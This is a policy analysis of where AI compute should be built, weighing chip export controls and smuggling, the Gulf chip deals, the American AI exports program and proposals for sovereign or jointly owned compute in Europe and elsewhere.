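CSIS gives the best defense of the rule. Governments cannot police every buyer, so the rule was meant to reduce the total compute moving through weakly supervised countries, leaving less to divert. This argument supports caps on those countries. It does not apply to countries that enforce export controls well, so the rule exempted most of them.

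Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which may be just as important. CSIS cites a projection that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would be leasing 628 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia by 2027. That would be about 400,000 to 570,000 H100-equivalents if the sites held as many per gigawatt as recent American ones (640,000 to 900,000), close to the median estimate for smuggling. The true number is probably lower, because some of the space may hold ordinary servers. Onshoring would remove the Malaysian chips, but so would a rule about customers, like the one BIS adopted in November.

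Rhodium Group's scenarios also suggest that enforcement can substantially widen the American compute lead over China without moving any data centers. Its analysts compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. Strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to H200 sales to China, would raise the American lead in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times.

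### Whether buyers can go elsewhere

The main objection to onshoring is that countries that cannot buy enough American chips will look for other suppliers. Brookings argued that the Diffusion Rule would create an artificial shortage in about 150 countries, and that countries such as Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates had the means to build supply chains outside American control, probably with closer ties to China. CSIS expected a slower change, in which some middle-tier countries might settle for a modest AI industry of their own, with open models and less advanced chips, to avoid depending on Washington. The cap would also have become more restrictive each year, since each country's allowance of about 50,000 H100s through 2027 amounted to only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips.

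Supporters reply that nobody else can fill the orders. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, the totals are 880,000 and 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the share is only 6%.

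Epoch AI based its estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips on how much memory the company could get, since memory limits its production. The fastest AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor very quickly, and Chinese factories make little of it. The estimate includes 750,000 chips with slower memory, 430,000 that use foreign memory Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in, and about 320,000 of a newer model, most of them with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Huawei reportedly expects to ship the same number. The stockpile will probably run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

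In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the existing export controls should therefore stay. CSIS also accepts that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term.

Rising demand in China leaves Huawei with even fewer chips to export. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, partly because shipments of Nvidia's H200 to China have stalled, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). This shows that buyers switch when American chips are unavailable and their government wants them to. But SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a model by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, which still served most of its users on Western hardware.

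Huawei's small output is a stronger objection to Brookings's argument than to CSIS's. Huawei cannot supply 150 countries, but a single country's full allowance under the Diffusion Rule was only about 6% of Huawei's 2026 output, so Beijing could equip a few friendly governments if it put them ahead of Chinese buyers. Those governments might not need the best chips. On Epoch AI's assumed prices, Nvidia's B300 gives about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's newest chip, but the two may be equal in memory speed per dollar, which matters more for some kinds of inference. The caps never took effect, so nobody knows how many countries would have switched to Huawei.

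### Dependence on Taiwan

Critics also object that onshoring leaves American data centers dependent on Taiwanese chips. CFR's *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that a war over the island would put American AI companies at risk. Moving the chip factories to the United States would help only partly. Ruberry (2026) notes in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that more than 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy comes from China.

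Supporters can reply that China would suffer more. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. The researchers used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to trace chips into the products that contain them. They then modeled a shock to Taiwan's output and a break in trade between China and the United States. In figures published by Insurance Journal (2026), the first year of a war over Taiwan shrinks China's economy by 11% and America's by 6.6%.

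Both estimates cover whole economies, including phones, cars and appliances, so they are little help in judging who would lead in AI. New American AI chips come almost entirely from Taiwan, while China makes some of its own, so a long interruption could hurt American AI more than the economic figures suggest.

A better argument for supporters is that a country keeps the chips it already has. At the end of 2025 the United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million. If Taiwan had stopped production then, and Huawei had kept making 880,000 a year, China would have needed about 14 years to catch up. This estimate is rough because chips wear out and Huawei's output might grow, or fall once it runs out of foreign memory. Still, a large stock at home would give the United States several years to build other factories. This argument applies almost as well to chips in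 Canada as to chips in Texas.

Export controls may also make a conflict over Taiwan more likely. China's need for the island's factories has given it a reason not to attack, an idea known as the "silicon shield". Lawfare suggests that the shield may be weakening as the United States cuts China off from the best Taiwanese chips. This risk comes from denying chips to China, regardless of where American companies build their data centers.

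### What would count against the case

Each step of the argument makes a prediction, and supporters should count its failure as evidence against that step. The first step is that compute decides who leads. If so, Chinese developers should not be able to match American ones for long with a small fraction of the chips. Similar test scores would not be enough to persuade anyone who agrees with RAND, since RAND expected those. Revenue is one possible measure. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. If that figure rose sharply while China's share of compute stayed near 10%, the first step would look much weaker, though low prices and closed markets also affect revenue.

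The November 2026 rule will test the claim that chips abroad cannot be kept from rivals. If Malaysia keeps adding data centers while the gap between its trade records and China's closes and investigators find few new cases of diversion, licenses and inspections will have done what onshoring was supposed to do. If chips keep disappearing at the same rate despite the licenses, the case for keeping them at home will be stronger.

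Brazil will test whether buyers can switch suppliers. Brookings named it in 2025 as a country able to find other suppliers, and since November most foreign companies have needed a license to bring advanced chips there. Large Huawei orders from Brazil or Malaysia in the next two years would be strong evidence that restrictions drive customers away. Huawei output well above 1% of Nvidia's, the level Epoch AI expects if Huawei has only Chinese memory, would also be strong evidence.

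The benefit of restricting chips abroad also depends on how fast China's chip industry grows. In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030, if the industry grows slowly, strict controls leave the United States with 17 times as much compute as Chinese firms can use, compared with 5 times under a more permissive policy. If it grows quickly, strict controls leave the United States with 5 times as much, compared with 3 times under the permissive policy. By these estimates, if Chinese factories expand quickly, restricting chips abroad gains much less than it seemed to in 2025, while the burden on foreign buyers stays the same.

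## The case for building among allies and selling abroad

Two groups in Washington want American companies and chips in data centers abroad. One thinks the United States cannot build enough compute alone and should share the work with democratic allies. The other wants American systems in as many countries as possible before Chinese ones arrive, and cares less about which countries host them. The two groups agree about most sales to Japan or Germany and disagree mainly about the Persian Gulf.

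### A coalition of democracies

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the fullest case for the first view.

Advocates of building among allies argue that the United States needs partners, first because of electricity. AI data centers will probably draw more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. The American grid has about 1,250 gigawatts of generating capacity, and by one estimate it gained only about 50 gigawatts of round-the-clock capacity between 2000 and 2023. Advocates also cite political opposition at home. Polls show that data centers are unpopular, and legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new ones. Some foreign customers will also need compute nearby, because privacy laws keep certain data inside the country or because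 a distant server would respond too slowly for services such as live translation.

Allies could supply energy and capital that the United States lacks. Canada has hydroelectric power, Northern Europe has wind and a cool climate, and Australia has sun. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also expect voters to object less if no single country hosts all the construction.

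The electricity comparison is weaker than it looks. China generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours in 2023, against 4,300 in the United States and 1,900 in India (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). The United States and India together fall 3,300 short of China, a gap that Europe, Japan and the other allies would have to fill. Total output is also a poor guide to where a new data center can get a connection, because a power plant in France cannot supply one in Ohio. Most of the allies in the paper's own financial model build more slowly than the United States, some much more slowly. For now they are most useful as places to build when American sites run short, and the case for them gets stronger if American construction slows.

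The coalition would be "a loose network of partners", with no treaty or headquarters and no need to agree on every question of AI policy. Countries would group themselves by issue. Those with minerals or money to invest would make supply deals, those with AI security institutes would do safety research together, and larger groups such as the G7 would handle taxes.

Members would contribute fast permits, land, clean power and public capital. They would also reduce obstacles for one another, for example by speeding up security reviews of allied investments and adopting common testing rules for AI developers. In return they would get jobs and tax revenue from hosting, legal authority over the sites, and possibly easier access to chips. The paper suggests export tiers like those in the Diffusion Rule, but negotiated with allies. The United States would share the cost of competing with China and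 give its partners less reason to make separate deals. France and the UAE are already planning a joint data center worth more than $30 billion, with money from MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues are not asking for a faster buildout overall, only for more of it to happen in democracies.

### Selling the whole system

Trump administration officials put more weight on winning customers. William Kimmitt, who heads the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's export promotion office, wants the next generation of AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values". His colleague David Fogel called the contest with China "a race America has to win", according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), an Indian news agency report. Chip sellers, who profit from each sale, share the goal.

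The main tool is the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order. Groups of companies, called consortia, offer foreign buyers a complete AI system, and the government helps to sell it. The terms are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026):

- A package must cover five layers: hardware (which can include cloud services), data preparation, AI models, security, and applications for particular uses such as health care.
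- An American company must lead the consortium.
- American manufacturing should account for at least 51% of the value of the hardware.
- Americans must own at least 51% of the company that owns the model. An American company may also build on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, unless the developer is from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.
- No member, subcontractor or local partner may be from a country of concern or under its control.

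The hardware rule could be hard to meet because Taiwan makes nearly all advanced chips. Commerce therefore treats the 51% threshold as a presumption, so a package that falls short can still qualify.

American diplomats present the chosen packages to foreign governments as a menu. The companies may get referrals for federal financing and faster review of their export licenses, but Commerce guarantees neither a license nor a loan. The office received 78 applications by the June 30 deadline, three times its estimate, and officials warned that they were short of staff. Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that on November 16 Commerce named the first 33 consortia in the program, which it was by then calling the American SI Exports Program. Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering all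 five layers.

These terms do not require the chips to be abroad. Because cloud services count as hardware, a consortium could serve a foreign ministry from a data center in Virginia. Salesforce, a business software company, runs its package on its own cloud, on American infrastructure. The program could therefore increase foreign use of American AI while leaving most of the compute in the United States, which would suit many supporters of onshoring.

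Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry that officials will approve deals that industry would have made anyway. They want the program used as economic statecraft, and its terms partly serve that goal. Commerce gives more credit to proposals for markets where buyers are choosing between American technology and a rival's, but it can approve a package for any market. Whether the program changes any buyer's choice will be hard to judge until the 33 consortia start signing contracts.

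### Pax Silica

The State Department runs a separate initiative, Pax Silica, to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to chips. It had 24 member countries by late June 2026, and 35 countries had signed a related statement on AI opportunity, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands were among the new signatories that month (*US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains*, 2026). Members include Japan, Australia and South Korea but also Kazakhstan, so democracy is not a condition of membership.

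The projects so far are small and mostly concern trade. They include $50 million for Panama to set up a logistics platform for AI goods, a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University, and an economic security zone in the Philippines. The latest step is a supply chain declaration by the United States and nine partners, and a proposed $250 million fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) questions how Washington will pay for and monitor these commitments.

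None of these projects is a data center. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman 2026) estimates that a gigawatt of AI compute costs $30 billion to $50 billion. At that price, the whole fund would pay for less than 1% of a one-gigawatt site. In June, Phillips-Robins and colleagues called Pax Silica a good first step but saw few signs of the tools needed to turn it into a compute coalition, and the fund is too small to change that.

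### The Gulf agreements

The Gulf deals are the ones that could move large numbers of chips.

| Host | Chips | Recipients | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Up to 500,000 a year in a preliminary deal of May 2025 | G42 and American companies | Approved companies exempt from licenses since July |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 approved in November 2025 | Humain | Some delivered; Humain had announced 600,000 over three years |
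| Qatar | Up to 300,000 through 2028 | 100,000 for QAI, the national AI company; 200,000 for data centers run by American companies | Announced November 23 |

The deals follow a similar pattern, in which the Gulf state promises investment in the United States and security controls on the chips, and Washington approves the sales. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) mentions no matching investment like the UAE's, only an earlier economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion. Qatar accepted rules on physical and remote access and on checking customers' identities, and BIS will monitor compliance. If the chips need about as much power as those planned for other Gulf sites, 300,000 of them would draw roughly 0.6 to 0.9 gigawatts.

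Chip shipments to the UAE were slow until this summer. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that G42 had received only a "first batch" of undisclosed size before July. On July 10 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE into the export control group that gets the most favorable treatment, alongside longstanding NATO allies. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests, including in the war with Iran. Freifeld reported that G42, its subsidiary Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI would no longer need licenses for AI chips in the UAE.

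Lawyers and critics disagree about how much the rule loosened export controls. Just Security's article describes "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42, which could now buy millions of chips without the security conditions on earlier shipments. Two law firm publications, Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), say the rule widens exceptions to licensing rather than abolishing it, and that BIS must approve each recipient by name. For G42, which BIS has approved, the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing in practice, but Emirati companies without approval gain much less.

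The critics' main complaint is that Washington got little in return. Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would become an American company with mostly American investors, but the UAE made no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The article is not an independent judgment on the Gulf, because it was written in part by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who also co-wrote the coalition paper.

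Critics also point to financial ties between the UAE and the Trump and Witkoff families. Before BIS approved G42's chips in November 2025, the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company the two families founded. MGX used that company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and under the July rule the government will "favorably review" license applications involving MGX. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The sequence does not prove that the payments influenced the licenses, but it makes the official security reasons harder to trust.

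Leakage to China is the most concrete objection. American lawmakers have repeated intelligence warnings about the UAE's relationship with China, and G42 has reported ties to Huawei. Until July, American limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centers were conditions of the export licenses, so Just Security's article warned that the limits would disappear with the licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule addresses most of that concern by applying its remote access limits to data centers "wherever located". The rule still exempts small rentals, and it depends on the operator finding out who owns each customer, which is difficult when the customer is a front company.

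### Whether Gulf monarchies are fit hosts

Soliman, of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the Gulf still has patient state capital, cheap energy and a central location despite the war. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together plan 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI capacity. A round trip from South Asia to a Gulf data center takes 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 milliseconds to one on the American East Coast.

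The argument about money is the least convincing of the three. Soliman writes that no other class of investor pays $30 billion to $50 billion for a one-gigawatt site, but according to the Carnegie paper, the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute this year, enough for 13 to 22 such sites. Being close to users matters for voice assistants or robots but much less for a model that spends minutes on a task. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the delay from distance is not significant for most AI use today, though they expect it to matter more.

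The objections to building in the Gulf are mainly political. Gulf governments have close ties to Beijing and want AI for surveillance and social control, and the more compute they host, the more influence they have over how others use it. The region is also dangerous. Iran struck Amazon data centers there in March. Electricity is another constraint, since the Gulf states together generated only about 800 terawatt-hours in 2023. Ten gigawatts running all year would use 88 terawatt-hours, about a tenth of that total, so the Gulf could plausibly power its own plans. It could not power the 100 gigawatts that the world may need by 2030, which would take more than all of its 2023 output.

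Supporters of the deals reply that the Gulf will build anyway and that it is better if it uses American technology. The UAE's ambassador said in May that his country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. But China could not have replaced the American offer. Nvidia's 2026 chips average almost four H100-equivalents each, so 500,000 of them would provide nearly 2 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the computing power of all the chips Huawei is expected to make this year. Washington therefore had more bargaining power with the UAE than with countries that want a few thousand chips, and it could have asked for more.

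The reply is stronger for models and applications. A government can run Chinese open-weight models on American chips, so selling it the chips doesn't determine which country's AI its schools and hospitals will use. This is the best argument for packages that cover all five layers.

Carnegie's position is less strict than its language about democracy suggests, since the paper accepts that the United States should work with the Gulf and warns only against relying on it too heavily. The Diffusion Rule set a 7% cap, but the paper gives no limit, so coalition supporters who want to keep the Gulf's share small will need to propose their own.

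### Jobs and revenue

Supporters of building at home can use Carnegie's own arguments. If hosting brings construction work and taxes, those benefits go to another country whenever a site is built in Norway or Qatar. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also suggest that countries may need as much frontier AI activity as possible where they can tax it, in case automation shifts income from wages to company profits.

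Most of the money goes to the same sellers wherever the site is. Chips and other computing equipment account for about 80% of the capital cost of an AI data center, according to Bank of America research that the paper cites. On a $40 billion site, that is $32 billion, leaving $8 billion for buildings, cooling and power systems, where local firms have the best chance of winning work. US earnings from the equipment are largely profits for designers such as Nvidia, because the factories are mostly in Asia, so officials' promises of American jobs from chip exports deserve some doubt. The United States loses tax revenue if the site would otherwise have been in Ohio, but it loses little if Ohio had no power for it. The American share of new compute is still rising, so exports have not yet caused a net shift of data centers abroad.

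### A voice or a service

Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that a viable strategy must be more than "buy America", but the exports program is close to just that. Foreign companies can join but not lead a consortium. They can be the main hardware supplier, or provide the models, only in exceptional cases and only in packages for their home country. Mistral, the French model developer, could supply the models in a package for France under this exception, but not in one for Belgium.

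Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, describes it as "a two-way street" whose members help set priorities. In August, however, the department prepared a letter telling the 35 governments that had signed the AI statement in June to choose between the American coalition and Beijing's rival framework, according to *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). Those governments might not have expected an ultimatum after signing a statement about opportunity.

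Carnegie's coalition offers more, but it has no treaty or vote, which limits what members can count on. Influence goes to the countries that contribute the most. The Netherlands makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs, so Washington has reason to listen to it. A country that offers only land and customers has little to bargain with, and no agreement to enforce if Washington changes the terms.

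## The case for national or jointly owned compute

Many governments outside the United States and China do not want to depend on terms that Washington can change. They want sovereign compute, which they can keep using and direct without another state's permission. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in September 2025 that "a European AI is essential for our future independence". Most of these governments are building at home, but a small group of analysts wants them to pool their money and build together.

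### What governments want it for

The most urgent reason for a country to own compute, alone or jointly, is to keep AI available in a crisis. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, then the leading model, over domestic cybersecurity concerns. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that officials never seriously considered the effect on allies. The model was back on July 1, Lawfare reported, and users still had Anthropic's older Opus models in the meantime, so the episode was a mild version of what allied governments fear. Owning chips would not have prevented it, because the allies lost access to a model rather than to compute. To keep using AI through a cutoff, a country needs both chips and a model it can run on them, such as one with open weights.

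Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, describe a dilemma for "bridge powers", countries with AI talent and some compute but too little to keep up alone. If these countries rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can restrict the service, copy sensitive data or raise the price, but without those models their economies and armed forces fall behind.

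Governments also want to enforce their own laws, which is harder when a service runs abroad. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) cites the South Korean data protection authority's investigation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek over user data sent overseas. Licenses often restrict defense use. The terms of Meta's Llama models prohibit most military uses even though the weights are open, and Abecassis and colleagues argue that defense planners should not rely on access that a supplier can revoke.

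A country that only hosts compute cannot easily tax AI profits that go to owners abroad, which is a reason to own compute as well. Finally, Abecassis and colleagues expect countries with their own frontier AI to help write international rules instead of accepting rules that others write.

These aims require very different amounts of compute. A few thousand chips could keep essential public services running on an open-weight model. Gaining a say in global rules probably requires a large share of the world's compute, or a model that others want.

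### Degrees of sovereignty

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat sovereignty as a scale with four parts: data, compute, models and norms. Norms means that a system reflects local languages, values and cultural priorities. Each part gets a score from 0 to 1, which rises with spending but more slowly as spending grows. The overall score is a weighted average:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

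The weights add up to 1, and each government sets them according to its priorities. The score for models also depends on data and compute:

M = 1 − e^(−a·x) + θ·D·C, up to a maximum of 1

Here x is direct spending on models, a is how productive that spending is, and θ is how much data and compute reinforce each other. Suppose direct spending alone gives a model score of 0.3, θ is 0.4 and the data score is 0.8. The model score is then 0.46 with a compute score of 0.5, but 0.33 with a compute score of 0.1. A country that pays for models but neglects chips therefore gets a lower model score for the same direct spending.

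The formula also shows a weakness of the approach. With equal weights, a country that scores 0.9 on both data and norms, 0.2 on models and zero on compute gets 0.5 overall, even though it could not run anything in a cutoff. An average is useful to a finance ministry dividing a budget, but a country's weakest component matters most in a crisis.

Singh and Sengupta also argue that a country should open up to foreign clouds, models and research until the benefit of a little more openness equals the added risk. They find that India has footholds in data, compute and norms but is weaker in models, and that some openness, with safeguards, is best for Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

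*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty (jurisdiction and ownership) from operational sovereignty (the practical ability to run the systems). A region may have enough power and cooling for small jobs that can wait but not for large-scale training, so it is sovereign for only some uses.

In the twentieth century, American and British oil companies held concessions in the Middle East that gave them exclusive rights to land, which weakened the host states' control of their own territory until those states nationalized the industry. Yew and colleagues see a similar risk today because the companies selling "sovereign" clouds, models and data centers get to define what "sovereign" means. A government can own a building full of Nvidia chips and still depend on outsiders to make it useful.

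They acknowledge that the comparison with oil is imperfect, since oil companies came to extract a resource and AI companies come offering one. A state that nationalized an oil field still had the oil underground, but a state that seized a data center would have chips that age within a few years and would need the same foreign suppliers to replace them. Sovereignty over compute is therefore harder to gain by decree than sovereignty over oil.

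### What governments are building

The EU's main program is its AI Gigafactories. On July 30, 2026, the EU invited bids for up to seven sites, four with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). If all seven are built, they will have at least 600,000 chips. The announced cost is €30 billion, with about €10 billion from the EU and its member states and the rest from private investors. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that most of the public money is not yet certain and that the chips will be American.

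The EU and its member states promise to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than pay for its construction. This gives investors a guaranteed customer. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU's share can be at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match it. The EU has committed €1 billion, and another €4 billion depends on a post-2027 budget that governments have not yet agreed.

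Operators have to find other customers for the remaining capacity, which may include the big American cloud companies. The tender allows such customers to run their part independently, and their services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". If member states only match the EU's 17%, public purchases will cover about a third of the cost of the equipment. European governments may therefore be able to direct much less than the whole of a gigafactory.

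The program is already late. The EU moved the first deadline from November 12 to December 3 after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). According to the *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, it then gave bidders for one of the two parts of the tender until February 4, 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures. The plan in July was to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months, so the first are unlikely to open before the second half of 2028.

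At least one bid crosses borders. Nokia, Telia and three other companies have formed a consortium to bid for an AI gigafactory (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). The consortium would put computing capacity in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Evertiq, *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics*, 2026).

France plans to contribute €100 million to the EU's planned gigafactories, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*, a small sum compared with the private projects planned in France. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, projects that France will have 37% of Europe's AI compute by 2031 and lists a planned British site of more than 500 megawatts. Britain's University of Bristol is working with France's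 national computing agency on ways to train models across several centers while each center keeps control of its own data.

India has budgeted 10,000 crore rupees, about $1.14 billion, for its IndiaAI Mission, which pays for computing capacity and for models in Indian languages. It has deployed 34,381 AI chips through 14 cloud providers, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026). Even if all of them were H100s, they would provide only about a third of the computing capacity Colossus 1 had when it opened in 2024. Companies have announced far larger sites in India, one of 3 gigawatts and two of 1 gigawatt each.

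South Korea, an American ally, has announced compute sites of 3 gigawatts and 1 gigawatt. Its interest in sovereign AI is partly about norms. OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan, contrary to Seoul's position, and the answer spurred Korean efforts to build national language models.

### What share Europe could reach

Europe 2031 estimates that Europe currently has about 5% of the world's AI compute. In its default forecast, the share rises to 8% in 2028 and falls back to just over 5% in 2031. Europe's capacity would still grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, but the world's would grow to about 370.

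The forecast makes several assumptions:

- World growth slows from 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of limits on the machines that print the most advanced chips.
- Companies build most of the European data centers they have announced.
- European policy stays about as ambitious as it is now.
- Chip factories are already close to full output, so a chip that goes to Europe is one that another region does not get.

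The fall after 2028 may partly reflect incomplete data, because companies have probably not yet announced many of the sites that will open in 2030 and 2031. Europe 2031 acknowledges that its database may miss such sites, and that some announced sites may never open. It calculates the figure for the United States, a little under 70% in 2031, by subtracting the other regions from the total.

In a second scenario, Europe decides in 2026 to pursue a much larger share and reaches 15% by 2031. Most of the extra capacity arrives in 2030 and 2031 and would otherwise have gone to the United States, whose share falls by about nine percentage points. Europe would need about 55 gigawatts, 34 more than in the default forecast. At the $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt that Soliman estimates for the Gulf, the extra capacity would cost $1 trillion to $1.7 trillion.

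Both forecasts include American companies' data centers in Europe, and the 15% scenario relies partly on attracting more American investment, so Europe could reach 15% and still have little sovereign compute. The gigafactories' 600,000 chips would draw roughly 1.1 gigawatts, about 5% of the European total that Europe 2031 forecasts for 2031 if policy doesn't change.

### Proposals for joint ownership

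The economic argument for pooling is that training a model costs about the same however many people use it, so ten countries that train one together each pay roughly a tenth of what they would alone. The cost of inference rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own. Abecassis and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, expect the leading training cluster to cost about $21 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. They want bridge powers to form a partnership that trains frontier models and shares them, with the European particle physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

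Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks such a project would cost far more, about $500 billion over four years. Of that, $275 billion to $300 billion would go to data centers and about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts. Another $65 billion would go to staff, including buying researchers out of their shares in American labs. About $80 billion would pay for measures to keep voters' support, such as lower electricity prices and payments to host regions. The two proposals' figures differ partly because one covers a single cluster and the other covers everything needed to run a competitive lab.

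A third proposal is for open models. In the Taipei Times (2025), Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan call for an "Airbus for AI", a public-private international lab that would train base models and give them away. In *AI Multilateralism*, they suggest that a small coalition start with pilot projects, such as monitoring for biological threats, on a 36-month plan.

| Proposal | Who would own it | Where it would stand | Who could stop it |
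|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | Member states, which share costs and benefits | A few core sites, fewer than the number of members | No rule; member states oversee leaders who run it day to day |
| Leicht | Governments, with some private investors later | Several countries in a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia | Hard for one member, because most resources are committed in advance |
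| Taylor and Tan | Governments and private partners | No site named | Nobody could recall a model once it is public |

None of the proposals settles who could shut the facility down. A host government could close the site whatever the founding agreement said. Spreading the chips over several countries would limit the effect of a closure, but it would make the largest training runs harder. Members would also have to agree on whether one of them could halt a training run it considered dangerous, which is a different power from withdrawing its money.

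The political obstacles are at least as large. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees, and expects Washington to offer individual members better terms if they leave. Leicht concedes that the project will probably not happen. Recent events support that view. The EU joined Pax Silica in late June 2026, within weeks of the Fable 5 withdrawal, despite France's initial opposition. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* attributes such choices to middle powers' lack of a framework of their own.

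Others want a joint project because it might reduce racing between developers and leave more time to deal with the risks. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* considers a single international project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Such a project might slow the race, but it could also concentrate power. A middle-power lab would instead add a competitor. Abecassis and colleagues reply that a lab known for safety would push rivals to improve, because they compete for the same researchers. That may be true of recruiting, but it gives no reason to expect rivals to slow down.

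### The main objections

Even Leicht's $500 billion project would buy only about 1.5% of the compute that *Europe 2031* forecasts for the world in 2031. This small share is less of a problem for a lab than for a country that wants to influence the whole market, because a lab needs only enough chips to train a leading model and serve its few early customers. The project would cost about $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the biggest American technology companies together are spending on compute this year.

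Leicht rejects cheaper versions of such projects, such as a "fast-follower", a developer that stays some months behind the leaders. Leicht argues that a fast-follower cannot protect its country if Washington restricts access to the best models and they prove decisive, and that importing models is cheaper if Washington does not restrict access. Leicht overlooks the possibility of a broad but temporary cutoff, during which a weaker domestic model would be very valuable. The cheapest defense against such a cutoff is a reserve of chips with an open-weight model ready to run, which many countries could afford without joining any project.

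**Foreign chips.** Every program and proposal described here depends on American-designed chips, at least at the start. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend investing in chipmaking in parallel. Leicht proposes threatening retaliation. If Washington blocked the project's chips, the members would withhold things American chipmakers need, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. This approach would use up bargaining power that Europe might want for other purposes, and it would require every member to hold firm.

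World compute is growing 2.2-fold a year, so a stock of chips that stops growing loses more than half of its share of the world total in twelve months. Owned chips therefore protect a country much better against a short interruption than against a long embargo.

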